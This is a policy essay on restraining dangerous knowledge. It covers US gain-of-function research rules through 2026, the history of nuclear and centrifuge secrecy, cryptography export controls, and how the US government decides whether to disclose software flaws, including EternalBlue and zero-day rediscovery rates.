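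The new policy covered more germs than the 2017 framework, which had applied to those likely to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent. It added germs that would probably cause only moderate disease but could spread widely and uncontrollably among people. Institutions had a year to prepare, until 6 May 2025. On 5 May, President Trump signed an executive order telling officials to revise or replace the policy.

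The National Academies say the order rescinded the policy immediately, and Gillum, Knight and Vogel (2025), who studied how biosafety staff judged the policy, also describe it as "quickly rescinded". The government's later text only lists the policy among those being replaced. Biosafety offices had spent a year preparing for the rules that were now being withdrawn.

The order also suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning experiments that make a germ more harmful or more transmissible and could have serious consequences for society. It gave the science office 120 days to produce a replacement policy, but the office took more than 14 months. In the meantime, the suspension stopped a whole class of federally funded work, which no board had done.

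### The rules in late 2026

The replacement is the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July. It bans federal funding for experiments that seek or risk any of seven outcomes and could seriously harm society. The outcomes include making a germ spread more easily, infect new species or resist treatment. A footnote extends the ban to mirror organisms, so it now backs the scientists' own call for restraint. Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, reads the policy as prohibiting experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's.

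Borderline proposals go through several stages:

- The lead researcher states in writing whether the work falls under the ban or might do so.
- If it might, a committee of at least five people at the researcher's institution helps to weigh the risks and benefits.
- If an agency is considering funding the work, a single national body reviews it, normally within 90 days, and recommends what to do.
- The funding agency decides.

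The national body exists mainly to check that a proposal falls outside the ban. Agency heads can ask for a faster review in a declared emergency or when the work is critical to national security.

The American Society for Microbiology objected that the policy's broad categories would make it harder to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. The ban does not cover the development of essential medical products, but a laboratory studying how a virus might escape a vaccine could have trouble telling whether the ban applied to its work.

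The new system was slow to start. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice to grant-holders, said that projects the agency had already flagged would stay paused until it had set its own requirements. Agencies had 90 days to create the national body and 120 days, until 17 November, to publish guidance. A week after that deadline, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of policy changes, still listed no NIH guidance and described the flagged projects as paused. The ban was therefore stopping work before the board meant to sort the borderline cases had any decisions on public record.

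### Why refusals are so rare

All these arrangements have relied heavily on the people under review to identify their own risky work. A researcher who flags a proposal in 2026 faces extra paperwork and perhaps months of delay, while one who says it raises no concerns can usually carry on. To discourage false statements, the new policy allows the national body to audit up to a quarter of the "no concern" statements each year, and a laboratory that makes a false one can lose its federal funding for up to five years. This is a stronger check than the 2017 panel had, if the new body has the staff to carry out the audits.

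The boards have also lacked a veto, so a funding agency can hear a warning and pay for the work anyway. Senators Rand Paul and Gary Peters have proposed a Life Sciences Research Security Board to deal with this. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Washington must protect Americans from dangerous biological experiments* links their bill to its own proposal to take final approval of such grants away from the NIH. An independent board could reject a project without harming its own programme, but its members might also reject useful work because nobody would blame them for a discovery that never happened.

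A veto over grants would still not cover privately funded work. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* reports that earlier policies had not covered it and that Trump's order called for a strategy to do so. The 2026 policy requires institutions that take federal money for life sciences to report their privately funded work of this kind, but it only "strongly" encourages institutions with no federal money to follow similar procedures. According to the policy, stopping all such research would require legislation.

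The chemist Sean Ekins's experience shows how large this gap can be. At the workshop that the National Academies recorded, he described using his company's drug-discovery software to design molecules resembling the nerve agent VX, as a demonstration for a conference. He had no training in dual-use risks, and nobody assessed the project beforehand. "I own my own company, so I am the oversight," he told the audience. People later approached him wanting to use the technology to design chemical weapons, and he refused.

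Narrow lists were another problem. The 2012 policy applied to 15 named germs and toxins, none of them a coronavirus, so scientists could experiment on a coronavirus without the review that the same work on bird flu would have triggered. The 2026 policy replaces the list with descriptions of dangerous outcomes, which closes the loophole but leaves much more to judgement. Gigi Gronvall told the same workshop that a general threshold is hard to set, partly because nobody can reliably predict how a design will perform in the laboratory or how someone might misuse it.

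Defenders of the boards think they shouldn't be judged by how many projects they refuse. Diane DiEuliis of the National Defense University argued at the workshop that reviews and other small hurdles add up, until a would-be attacker decides that biology is too much trouble. Reviews may also lead honest scientists to drop a risky step before they apply, or to choose a safer strain after talking with a local committee. A former NIH science policy chief reminded senators that the government had repeatedly examined and revised its oversight over more than twenty years (Wolinetz, 2024). On this view, the long series of replacements shows that the system learns from its mistakes.

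This argument is partly right, since one of the 2017 panel's three cases ended in a safer experiment, which a count of refusals would miss. But a short list of refusals could mean either that a board deters dangerous proposals or that it never hears of them. Better evidence would come from comparing researchers' first drafts with the experiments they ran, and from checking a random sample of the proposals they did not flag. The 2026 policy allows for such checks and requires the national body to publish its recommendations each year, but it does not require anyone to count the experiments that scientists changed or abandoned before applying.

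## What has classification kept secret, and for how long?

American secrecy kept the central idea of the hydrogen bomb out of print for 28 years, but the Soviet Union tested a bomb based on it within five. Secrecy about codes did less well. Officials began trying to hold back academic research on the subject in the late 1970s, and the researchers went on publishing. Much of the difference comes from the kind of knowledge that officials wanted to hide, which may be any of four things:

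- the possibility, meaning that something can be done at all;
- the principle, or the idea that makes it work;
- the working detail, such as measurements, materials or computer code;
- practised skill, which people gain by doing the work and can't fully write down.

Someone who has never seen a soufflé learns from eating one that it can be made. The cook might then explain the principle, that beaten egg white traps air, and provide the working detail in a recipe. Even then, the guest's first few soufflés will probably collapse.

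### The physicists' own censorship

Physicists tried to keep the atomic bomb secret before any government took much interest in it. The attempt began with Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee who worried about nuclear chain reactions years before anybody knew how to start one. In 1935, according to Weart's *Scientists with a secret*, he proposed that physicists in a few countries show dangerous results only to one another. His British colleagues correctly thought the reactions he had in mind would not work, and they found the idea of secrecy alien.

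In January 1939, Szilard learned of nuclear fission, in which a uranium nucleus splits after a neutron (an uncharged particle) hits it. If the split releases more than one neutron, those can split further nuclei, and a chain reaction may follow. Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep such work secret. Fermi answered, "Nuts!" On 2 February, Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris that he might later cable a request to stop publishing. No cable came for weeks, so Joliot's team assumed that he had dropped the idea. In March they reported in *Nature* that fission releases neutrons.

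The Columbia physicists had just made the same discovery. Szilard and Edward Teller persuaded a reluctant Fermi to ask the *Physical Review* to hold their papers, and one of Szilard's friends cabled Paris with a full proposal. Authors would still send papers to journals to establish who had come first, but the journals would delay printing them while laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark exchanged manuscripts. Leading British physicists and Niels Bohr promised their support, though Bohr doubted that the plan could work.

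Joliot replied that his opinion was "to publish now". He disliked secrecy on principle and doubted that everyone would honour a pact promoted, as far as he knew, by two refugees loosely attached to Columbia. If others published first, he might also struggle to raise money for industrial nuclear power, which he thought was much closer than a bomb. An American press release had already mistakenly credited his discovery to a laboratory in Washington.

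His team's next paper, on 22 April, estimated that each fission releases three to four neutrons (the true figure is about 2.5). The paper prompted a British physicist to warn his government and three German scientists to write to theirs. Weart thinks Szilard came very close to success, and the French might have taken the plan more seriously if Fermi or Bohr had written to them. But the plan needed every capable laboratory to join, so it ended when one refused.

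The second attempt went better. Szilard withheld his own paper on reactor design in February 1940 and persuaded a few others to do the same. The most valuable result they held back was probably Fermi's measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons. A reactor needs a material that slows neutrons without absorbing too many to sustain the chain reaction, so carbon was suitable. German scientists later measured carbon's absorption incorrectly and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart suggests that publishing the correct figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

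In June 1940 two physicists at Berkeley published a step toward making plutonium, not realizing that their work was relevant to bombs. Scientists as far away as Britain protested. By then Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, had gotten the National Research Council to set up a committee on uranium papers, and he wrote to journal editors asking them to send it any manuscript on fission. Members reviewed the papers by mail, released the harmless ones and showed the rest to a limited number of researchers. Within weeks the committee had stopped all sensitive American publication on fission, with no government involvement.

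By that time German troops were overrunning France, and Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier. It also helped Breit that nearly every important American physics paper passed through one editor's office. He promised authors that their work would eventually appear with its original date, so they would still get credit for it despite the delay.

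The lack of publications was itself a clue to secret work. *Time* reported during the war that the *Physical Review* had shrunk from two issues a month to one, and that American scientific bodies had openly announced "voluntary censorship". According to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров* ("In 1913 the Russian physicist Georgy Flerov was born"), Flerov, a Soviet physicist serving as a lieutenant, noticed in 1942 that articles on nuclear physics had disappeared from foreign journals. He concluded that the West was building a bomb and wrote to Stalin.

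His letter probably mattered less than the story suggests. Högselius and Klüppelberg, in *Bomb Geographies*, date the first Soviet intelligence reports of the British and American projects to shortly after the German invasion of June 1941. Even before that, Maslov's *About Necessity to Organize Activities in the Use of Atomic Energy* (1941) had urged the Soviet defence commissar to act, citing research mostly published abroad. The possibility of a bomb was already "common knowledge" in 1939, according to *Nuclear Fission* (1986), a study of reactions to the discovery of fission.

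### Secret from birth

Governments normally classify information after an official has read it and judged that its release would do harm. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 reversed this procedure for nuclear weapons. It defined "restricted data" as all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing the material for them, or using that material to generate power. All such data was secret unless the new Atomic Energy Commission decided that it was safe to publish. A new bomb design was therefore secret as soon as a physicist thought of it, even if he had never worked for the government. Lawyers call such information "born secret" or "born classified". Congress rewrote the Act in 1954 so that private companies could build reactors, but kept this doctrine.

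By 1946 the government had already published a good deal about the bomb itself. Smyth's official history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, released days after the bombing of Nagasaki in August 1945, explained the physics and the main ways of producing bomb material but left out how to build the weapon. The bombings had shown that an atomic bomb was possible, so officials were now protecting the practical details and skills needed to build one.

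The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949. American intelligence had thought 1953 the most likely date. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, had given Soviet agents a description of the plutonium bomb in 1945, and the Soviet team largely copied it. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 therefore came too late to protect the design from the country that American officials feared most. It did cut off Britain, a wartime partner, from American nuclear information, and Britain then built and tested its own bomb in 1952.

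The Soviet project still needed four more years after it had the design, because it had to find uranium, build a reactor and extract plutonium. The shortage of material delayed it more than any remaining ignorance about the bomb.

### Three physicists and a library

In May 1964 Livermore, a weapons laboratory in California, began testing how much protection keeping nuclear bomb designs secret still gave. It asked young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public sources alone, as a small country might. The laboratory called this the Nth Country Experiment because France had become the fourth nuclear power and nobody knew how many would follow.

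David Dobson and David Pipkorn began the work part-time, and Robert Selden joined in 1965. Colleagues who knew about weapons could communicate with them only in writing, so that their reactions would not reveal anything. When the physicists wanted an experiment done, they described it on paper and the laboratory's specialists supplied the result. *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* (Frank, 1967) puts the total effort at three "man-years" over two and a half years, excluding the specialists' time.

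The physicists chose a plutonium design partly because the harder problem interested them more, although they could have finished a simpler uranium design much sooner. The laboratory judged that their bomb would have worked, with a force comparable to the Hiroshima bomb's. It was too big for a missile but would have fitted in an aircraft or a truck, according to the National Security Archive (2025), a research institute in Washington that publishes government records. The physicists saw no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb without a test explosion.

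Unlike the wartime scientists, the physicists knew from the start that a bomb was possible, an advantage that no later secrecy could remove. They could also read two decades of published work on explosives and reactors. However, Livermore hired selectively, and Frank did not think that just any three physicists could have done it. The experiment also tested the principle and the working detail only on paper. Nobody built the weapon, so it did not test the practised skill of machining and assembling the parts.

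According to the report's estimates, producing 50 kilograms of plutonium would have required a reactor and processing plants costing about $60 million, several hundred staff and around $10 million a year. A country that could afford to produce the plutonium could therefore also afford to employ three physicists.

The government still protects the result. When it released more of the records, it withheld the list of public books and articles that the physicists had used. Anyone can find the same publications in a library, along with many that are wrong or useless, but without the list they wouldn't know which ones led to a working design.

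### The hydrogen bomb in a magazine

In 1979 the government tested the "born secret" doctrine in court. Howard Morland, a freelance journalist with no clearance, had worked out how a hydrogen bomb uses a fission bomb to set off a much larger explosion. He relied on published sources, interviews and tours of weapons factories. He argued in his article, which was to appear in *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, that secrecy stifled public debate about the arms race.

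The government sued, and in March a federal judge, Robert Warren, blocked publication. He recognised that he was restricting the press but thought that wrongly allowing publication could contribute to nuclear war. The magazine's lawyers argued that the information was already public, and researchers found that Los Alamos had left sensitive reports on the open shelves of its library. In September a newspaper in Madison printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, that contained much of the same information. The government dropped the case the next day, and the magazine published the article in its November issue.

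The injunction had lasted about six months. An appeals court had heard the case but not ruled, so no higher court decided whether the government can forbid people to publish a weapon secret they worked out themselves. Readers could also infer from the lawsuit that Morland was largely right, because officials probably would not have gone to court over a harmless mistake.

American scientists discovered the principle behind the hydrogen bomb in 1951. The Soviet Union tested a bomb based on it in 1955, Britain in 1957, China in 1967 and France in 1968. Secrecy kept the principle from the public much longer than from governments with their own weapons laboratories, and no country is known to have built a hydrogen bomb because of Morland's article.

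### The gas centrifuge

Fewer than one in a hundred atoms of natural uranium can sustain an explosive chain reaction. To make a uranium bomb, a country must raise that share, a process called enrichment. A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning a uranium gas so fast that the heavier atoms drift outwards and the lighter, useful ones can be drawn off. The wartime American project abandoned centrifuges in 1944 because they kept breaking down.

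Engineers in the Soviet Union solved the problem. One of them was Gernot Zippe, an Austrian prisoner of war whom the Soviet authorities released in 1956. They did not let him take notes, but he recalled, "I had it in my head" (Electricity Forum, *Slender and Elegant, It Fuels the Bomb*). He rebuilt the centrifuge at the University of Virginia between 1958 and 1960. Wellerstein (2012) notes in *Zippe's Centrifuges* that this work, including the diagrams, seems to have been unclassified.

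American officials grew alarmed in early 1960, when a study for the Atomic Energy Commission found that a small secret centrifuge plant would not be too difficult to build. Even a country with little industry, it found, might make bomb material in about eight years. The commission's research director told colleagues that some 20 countries could build one. *The Gas Centrifuge Secret* (Burr, 2015) describes how the United States persuaded West Germany and the Netherlands to classify their centrifuge research, as Britain had already done. The governments later called this informal understanding a "gentlemen's agreement".

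They could not take back what scientists had already published, so they aimed to classify only new developments. The head of the Dutch programme thought that might be enough, because the Germans had published much of the theory but not the technical know-how. John McCone, who chaired the commission, doubted that anyone could control the secret but thought it "worth trying". News of the talks leaked to a trade publication within weeks, and by October *The New York Times* was reporting on its front page that a cheaper route to the bomb threatened arms control. According to Nuclear Engineering International, Zippe returned to Europe once the United States classified the technology and continued his work in industry there.

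Inside the United States, access to centrifuge information was tightly restricted. By the end of 1966, only about 500 or 600 Americans had held clearances for it (Burr gives both 495 and 600), compared with 20,000 for the older method of enrichment. In the mid-1970s, A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist working in the Netherlands, stole centrifuge designs there. He later supplied the technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. The designs alone were not enough for Pakistan, which also needed secret purchasing networks to obtain parts and equipment.

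Countries that developed the centrifuge without spying pose a more serious challenge to the policy. R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, studied the history of 21 centrifuge programmes and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries. He told MIT News for *3 Questions* that the technical barrier had gradually disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s, and he lists more than a dozen countries that developed the machine independently. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) concludes that nearly all states could build a basic centrifuge without foreign help or materials that export rules could withhold.

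Enriching uranium for a bomb had become a much smaller task by the 1960s. According to Kemp, quoted in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025), a few engineers and a few dozen technicians could by then have built a plant that would fit in a school cafeteria and enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year. Kemp thought the plant might cost as little as $20 million in 2014.

Iraq began its programme in 1987 with an old, unclassified American design but soon had trouble making the parts and running the machines, according to exportcontrols.info's *Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks*. It then sought help from a German company. Kemp accepts that some states, such as Libya, could not organise the research well enough to succeed. His evidence shows that secrecy could not permanently stop a capable country, but it is much weaker on how many years of delay secrecy caused,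 because nobody can know how long those programmes would have taken if everything had been published.

### Did control of the material do more than secrecy?

The nuclear secrets came out in roughly the same order each time:

| Kind of knowledge | Fission bomb | Hydrogen bomb | Gas centrifuge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility | Public speculation from 1939, proof in 1945 | Public by the early 1950s | Public well before 1960 |
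| Principle | Official account in 1945 | Soviet test in 1955, in print in 1979 | In open literature before 1960 |
| Working detail | Fuchs passed it on in 1945 | Still largely secret | Partly in Zippe's reports of 1958–60; Khan stole more in the 1970s |
| Practised skill | Each country had to build it up | Each country had to build it up | Zippe carried it abroad in 1956; Iraq still lacked it in 1987 |

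The fact that a technology was possible leaked first, because a single test or article reveals it to everyone. Practised skill stayed secret longest, since a country usually has to recruit people who have it or spend years acquiring it. But one person can also take that skill to another country, as Zippe did.

Many specialists argue that the difficulty of getting enriched uranium or plutonium slowed the spread of nuclear weapons far more than secrecy did. The history up to the 1960s supports them. Soviet scientists had the American design four years before they had a bomb, and the Nth Country physicists produced a credible design for a tiny fraction of what the plutonium would have cost. The National Security Archive still calls access to these materials the most significant barrier.

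But secrecy also helped to protect that barrier. Officials classified the centrifuge because it made the material easier to produce. A centrifuge plant can fit in a cafeteria, which makes it hard to find, and a chemist at the Oak Ridge laboratory warned in 1961 that the chances of locating a hidden one were "very poor". If Kemp is right, many countries have been able to cross the barrier for decades.

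Few of the countries able to build nuclear weapons have done so. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s, but in 2026 there were nine. Kemp points out that most countries that developed centrifuges stopped short of a weapon. He attributes this to alliances, trade and a widespread belief that responsible states do without one. LobeLog's *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* summarises his advice as relying less on restricting supplies and more on influencing what states want. Control of nuclear material probably mattered more than secrecy in the first two decades, but neither explains why so many capable countries have not built weapons since.

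### Codes, which need no uranium

Cryptography, the science of codes, had no scarce material to guard. A code is mathematics, and once someone has written it as a program, any computer can run it. The program also contains most of the practised skill, so a user needs to know very little.

For most of the twentieth century, governments employed nearly all experts in cryptography. That changed in 1976, when Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published a way for two strangers to agree on a secret key even if an eavesdropper hears every message. The following year, three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology devised RSA, a practical code in which anyone can encrypt a message with a public key but only the holder of the private key can read it.

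James Ellis, a British government codebreaker, showed in 1970 that public-key encryption was possible, and his colleague Clifford Cocks found a method equivalent to RSA in 1973. The government kept their work secret until 1997, 27 years after Ellis's result, but the principle stayed secret for only about six years because others discovered it independently.

The US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, was worried about this new public research. In July 1977 one of its employees, Joseph Meyer, wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional body that was about to hold a conference on related subjects. He warned that presenting such work to foreigners could break weapons export rules, which covered codes. The agency said he had written on his own initiative. Stanford's lawyers advised two of Hellman's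 students not to speak, so Hellman, whose job was more secure, presented their papers.

The government had a stronger power over inventors. A 1951 law lets it place a secrecy order on a patent application, making it a crime for the applicant to disclose the invention. In the spring of 1978 it imposed orders on George Davida, a computer scientist in Milwaukee who had designed a coding device, and on a group in Seattle with a cheap voice scrambler for radios and telephones. Both went to the press. The government lifted Davida's order within about two months and the other by October. Meanwhile, the Justice Department's lawyers advised that requiring a licence to publish privately developed cryptography would be unconstitutional.

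### A voluntary review that faded away

The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, then tried persuasion. At his urging, the American Council on Education, which represents universities, formed a group of mathematicians, computer scientists, lawyers and an NSA official. In February 1981 the group recommended a trial in which authors would send cryptography papers to the NSA before publication. The agency could ask for changes, an advisory committee could give an opinion if the two sides disagreed, and the author could publish anyway. Davida, a member of the group, dissented.

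Some researchers took part, and the agency objected to few of their papers. Others ignored the scheme, and during the 1980s it fell out of use. By 1989 such requests could achieve little. That year the NSA asked Xerox not to publish new codes designed there by Ralph Merkle, one of the students who had stayed silent in 1977. A reader of the manuscript passed a copy to John Gilmore, a programmer and activist, who posted it on the internet, and nobody was prosecuted.

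Breit had asked physicists for much the same thing in 1940 and got it within weeks, but he was a colleague and Germany was conquering Europe. The NSA was an intelligence agency that could read messages more easily if public codes stayed weak, so researchers had reason to suspect its advice. It also couldn't work through a single editor's office, as Breit had, because papers on cryptography appeared in several countries, in both mathematics and computing.

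### Commerce, free speech and the end of most export controls

Export controls lasted longer than the review, which professors had ignored, because companies with products to sell had to comply. In the early 1990s American firms could usually export mass-market software only if its keys were no longer than 40 bits (binary digits). A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰ possible values, or about a trillion. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, tried enough of them on borrowed computers to break a message from the Netscape web browser in eight days. Each extra bit doubles the work, so the same machines could never have searched the 128-bit keys in the American version of the browser.

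Online shopping made the export controls on encryption a commercial problem. Few people outside governments and banks had bought encryption in the 1970s, but by the late 1990s anyone who typed a credit card number into a web page depended on it. American companies complained that foreign customers would buy stronger products elsewhere, and a 1999 George Washington University survey counted 805 encryption products made in 35 other countries. The controls were costing American firms sales without keeping strong codes from foreigners. In 2015, long after anyone needed the weaker export-grade keys the controls had required, researchers found that attackers could trick many websites and browsers into using them.

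Meanwhile the courts were considering whether computer code is speech. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, had written a short encryption program called Snuffle. When he asked the State Department whether he could publish it, officials told him he needed an arms exporter's licence, and in 1995 he sued. Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled in 1996 that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, is protected speech. She later ruled that the licensing scheme was unconstitutional. An appeal court agreed in May 1999 by two votes to one, mainly because officials could refuse a licence with no clear standards, no firm deadline and no review by a judge.

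The appeal court then withdrew that decision to rehear the case with more judges. Before it could, the government changed the rules, and a court dismissed what remained of the case in 2003. Another challenger, the engineer Phil Karn, had lost in a lower court. The State Department had let him export a book containing encryption programs but not a disk with the same programs.

The new rules took effect in January 2000. Companies could sell retail encryption products with keys of any length to most of the world after a single technical review. Anyone could put freely available source code on the internet after notifying the government. Sales to a few embargoed countries remained illegal.

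Commercial pressure probably did more than the lawsuits to cause this. Bernstein wanted to publish source code, and a narrow exemption would have satisfied him, but the government also freed retail software, which no court had ordered it to do. The lawsuits better explain why the government treated source code leniently, since restrictions on it would have been the hardest to defend in court.

The principle of public-key codes was in print before Meyer wrote his letter, so the controls had not stopped anyone from learning it. But they did delay the everyday use of strong codes, perhaps by several years. That delay may have been very valuable to the NSA, but outsiders can't judge, because the agency's record of what it intercepted is classified. Governments also kept export licensing and later extended it to software for breaking into computers.

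## What has restrained hacking tools so far?

Three restraints on hacking tools exist: an American board that decides which software flaws to report for repair, international export controls on software for breaking into computers, and United Nations norms for how states should behave online. The board's process led to the disclosure of 39 flaws in 2023, and export law helped German prosecutors charge managers of a spyware company. But governments wrote all three for themselves, and each leaves them largely free to keep hacking.

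### The board that decides which flaws to keep

When an American agency finds a zero-day, it can tell the software's maker, who can fix it for everyone, or keep it secret and use it to break into foreign computers. Keeping it secret also leaves Americans who run the same software exposed. Since 2010, a board of officials has made this choice case by case under a formal procedure called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. "Equities" here means the interests each agency has at stake. The government kept the process secret until 2014. It published a revised charter in November 2017, after a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers had leaked the NSA's hacking tools, as Dark Reading's *White House Releases New Charter for Using, Disclosing Security Vulnerabilities* (2017) recounts.

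Ten departments and agencies sit on the board under that charter: Defense, State, Justice, Homeland Security, Energy, Commerce, the Treasury, the CIA, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the White House budget office. The NSA belongs to the Defense Department's delegation and also runs the board's secretariat. Nobody from outside the government takes part. The members weigh four things:

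- the danger of leaving the flaw open, including how many people use the product, how easily others could find the flaw and whether users would install a fix;
- the flaw's value for spying, policing and military operations;
- the damage to relations with companies if they learned that the government had known;
- the damage to relations with other countries.

The charter favours disclosure unless there is a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using the flaw. Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* describes the procedure. The agency that found the flaw recommends disclosing it or keeping it secret, the other agencies have five days to respond, and the board votes if they can't agree. The board reconsiders each undisclosed flaw every year, or within a day of learning that criminals or foreign governments are exploiting it.

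The board doesn't review flaws that an agency buys under a non-disclosure agreement or receives from a foreign government on similar terms. The agency only has to report that it acquired them. Sellers want such agreements when they plan to sell the same flaw to other customers, so other people are especially likely to know about the exempted flaws.

Agencies also ignored the process at first. Michael Daniel, who advised President Obama on cybersecurity, told Zero Day that between 2010 and 2013 only the NSA reviewed flaws, and it did so internally, without properly involving the other agencies.

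The public knows very little about the board's decisions. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* is a single page. It reports that the government disclosed 39 flaws in fiscal year 2023. Of these, 29 were new, and the other ten were flaws the board had chosen to keep secret in earlier years. The law also requires a count of the disclosed flaws that the makers then fixed, but the intelligence agencies don't collect that number.

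The page doesn't show how many flaws the government kept secret. Officials have claimed to disclose more than 90 per cent of the flaws they review. If that held in 2023, when there were 29 new disclosures, the government would have kept about three new flaws secret at most, but no outsider can check. A percentage also gives a flaw in an obscure printer the same weight as one in Windows.

Congress has put only the reporting duty into law, so a president can rewrite the other rules. Jason Healey of Columbia University told Zero Day that he could easily imagine the Trump administration reversing the default, so that agencies would keep a software flaw secret unless they had a reason to disclose it.

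### EternalBlue, from secret to worldwide attack

EternalBlue was the NSA's exploit for a flaw in the part of Windows that lets computers on a network share files and printers. Former officials told The Washington Post that the agency had used it for more than five years, and that some of them worried about what would happen if it leaked. If they were right about the dates, the NSA first decided to keep the flaw secret by early 2012, when by Daniel's account no other agency was properly involved. The government has not said whether the full board ever considered the flaw.

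The Shadow Brokers began releasing stolen NSA tools in August 2016. In January 2017, they advertised a set for attacking Windows. The NSA reportedly then warned Microsoft, which released a fix on 14 March. On 14 April, the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue for anyone to use.

On 12 May, attackers released WannaCry, a program that used EternalBlue to spread between computers and lock their files for ransom. It hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted roughly a third of England's hospital trusts, which cancelled thousands of appointments. The United States and Britain later blamed North Korea. In June, Russian military intelligence used the same exploit in NotPetya, an attack that began in Ukraine and did an estimated $10 billion of damage worldwide.

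Microsoft had released a fix 59 days before WannaCry struck, so the attack succeeded largely on machines whose owners hadn't installed it. Earlier disclosure would have given those owners years instead of weeks to install it, though some would probably still have put it off. The case therefore counts against keeping such a dangerous flaw secret, but it also shows that a fix does little until people install it.

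Using an exploit can also reveal it. The security company Symantec reported in 2019 that a Chinese group had been using versions of NSA tools since March 2016, before the Shadow Brokers released anything. In March 2017, Microsoft fixed one of the flaws the group had exploited. Symantec thought the group might have reconstructed the tools from traffic it captured during an American attack.

### How often do others find the same flaw?

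Apart from the risk of theft, the case for keeping a flaw secret depends on how likely someone else is to discover it independently. Two 2017 studies gave very different estimates of that likelihood.

For the RAND Corporation report *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) studied a private collection of more than 200 zero-day exploits covering 2002 to 2016. They estimated that outsiders would discover and disclose about 5.7 per cent of such a stockpile within a year. The exploits lasted 6.9 years on average, though a quarter lasted no more than a year and a half and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half. Once a researcher had found a usable flaw, turning it into a working exploit typically took 22 days.

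In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) counted how often a flaw reported in widely used software was also reported by somebody else. The rate was 12.7 per cent overall, 10.8 per cent for Google's Chrome browser between 2009 and 2017, and 21.9 per cent for its Android phone system in 2016–17. The paper's first version, in July 2017, gave higher figures. Naked Security reported that it covered more than 4,300 flaws in Chrome, Firefox, Android and OpenSSL (a widely used encryption library), and found that people rediscovered 15 to 20 per cent within a year.

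In that first version, Herr and colleagues also combined their rates with an estimate of how many flaws the NSA held. They calculated that rediscovery of flaws the government was keeping secret might account for up to a third of the zero-days detected in use each year. This calculation is much weaker evidence than the rates themselves, because it relied on the higher July rates and on a stockpile whose size outsiders can only guess.

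The two studies' results differ mainly because they examined different flaws. RAND's came from professional exploit developers, who had good reason to prefer flaws that others would struggle to find. The flaws in *Taking Stock* came from products that many researchers search with similar tools, often for a reward. More than 60 per cent of the rediscoveries in Chrome and Android occurred within a month of the first report.

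The rate also depends on the period measured. CyberScoop reported that RAND's rate was only 0.87 per cent after 90 days but 40 per cent over the full 14 years. Herr and Ablon (2017) presented their findings together in *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure* and warned in their slides that the choice of interval can change the answer considerably.

Neither study could count cases where a rival government found a flaw and told nobody. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that RAND measured how often flaws become public, which isn't quite what critics of stockpiling worry about most. Each study's figure is therefore better read as a minimum for how often someone else knows about the flaws that study covers.

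Both estimates also come from a time before AI could find flaws well. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes how Himanshu Anand, a security analyst, reported a serious flaw in an online shop in April 2026. The shop told him he was the eleventh person to report it in six weeks. In another case, a researcher had agreed with Linux distributors to keep a flaw quiet for five days while they prepared a fix, but other people found the same class of flaw and published it within hours. These anecdotes don't establish a new rediscovery rate, but they fit what one would expect when many people point similar AI models at the same code.

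The total numbers of disclosed and exploited flaws are rising as well. According to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026), Google's analysts found that monthly disclosures doubled from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. Attackers exploited an average of 11 zero-days a month, up from eight in 2025. But they exploited only about one in 431 of the flaws disclosed that year, so more known flaws don't lead to a matching number of attacks.

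AI affects the board's decisions in two ways. If it makes rivals more likely to find a given flaw, keeping that flaw secret is riskier and the flaw stays useful for less time. An agency with the same AI can also replace the flaws it gives up more easily, so it loses less with each disclosure. Both effects favour disclosing more, unless the agency decides to hold a larger stock to make up for the faster losses. Healey and Daniel (2026) argue in *After the Flood* that the process must change because of the coming flood of AI-found flaws.

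The White House has concentrated on fixing flaws. In July 2026 it set up Gold Eagle, a Treasury-run clearinghouse for AI-found flaws that builds on CERT/CC, according to AEI's *Is AI Moving Too Quickly for Cybersecurity*. Geller's (2026) *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* reported that experts called the government's promises for it overblown but thought it could help organisations decide what to fix first. A clearinghouse can only handle flaws that somebody has chosen to report, so the board's decision about which flaws to keep matters as much as before.

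### Export controls on intrusion software

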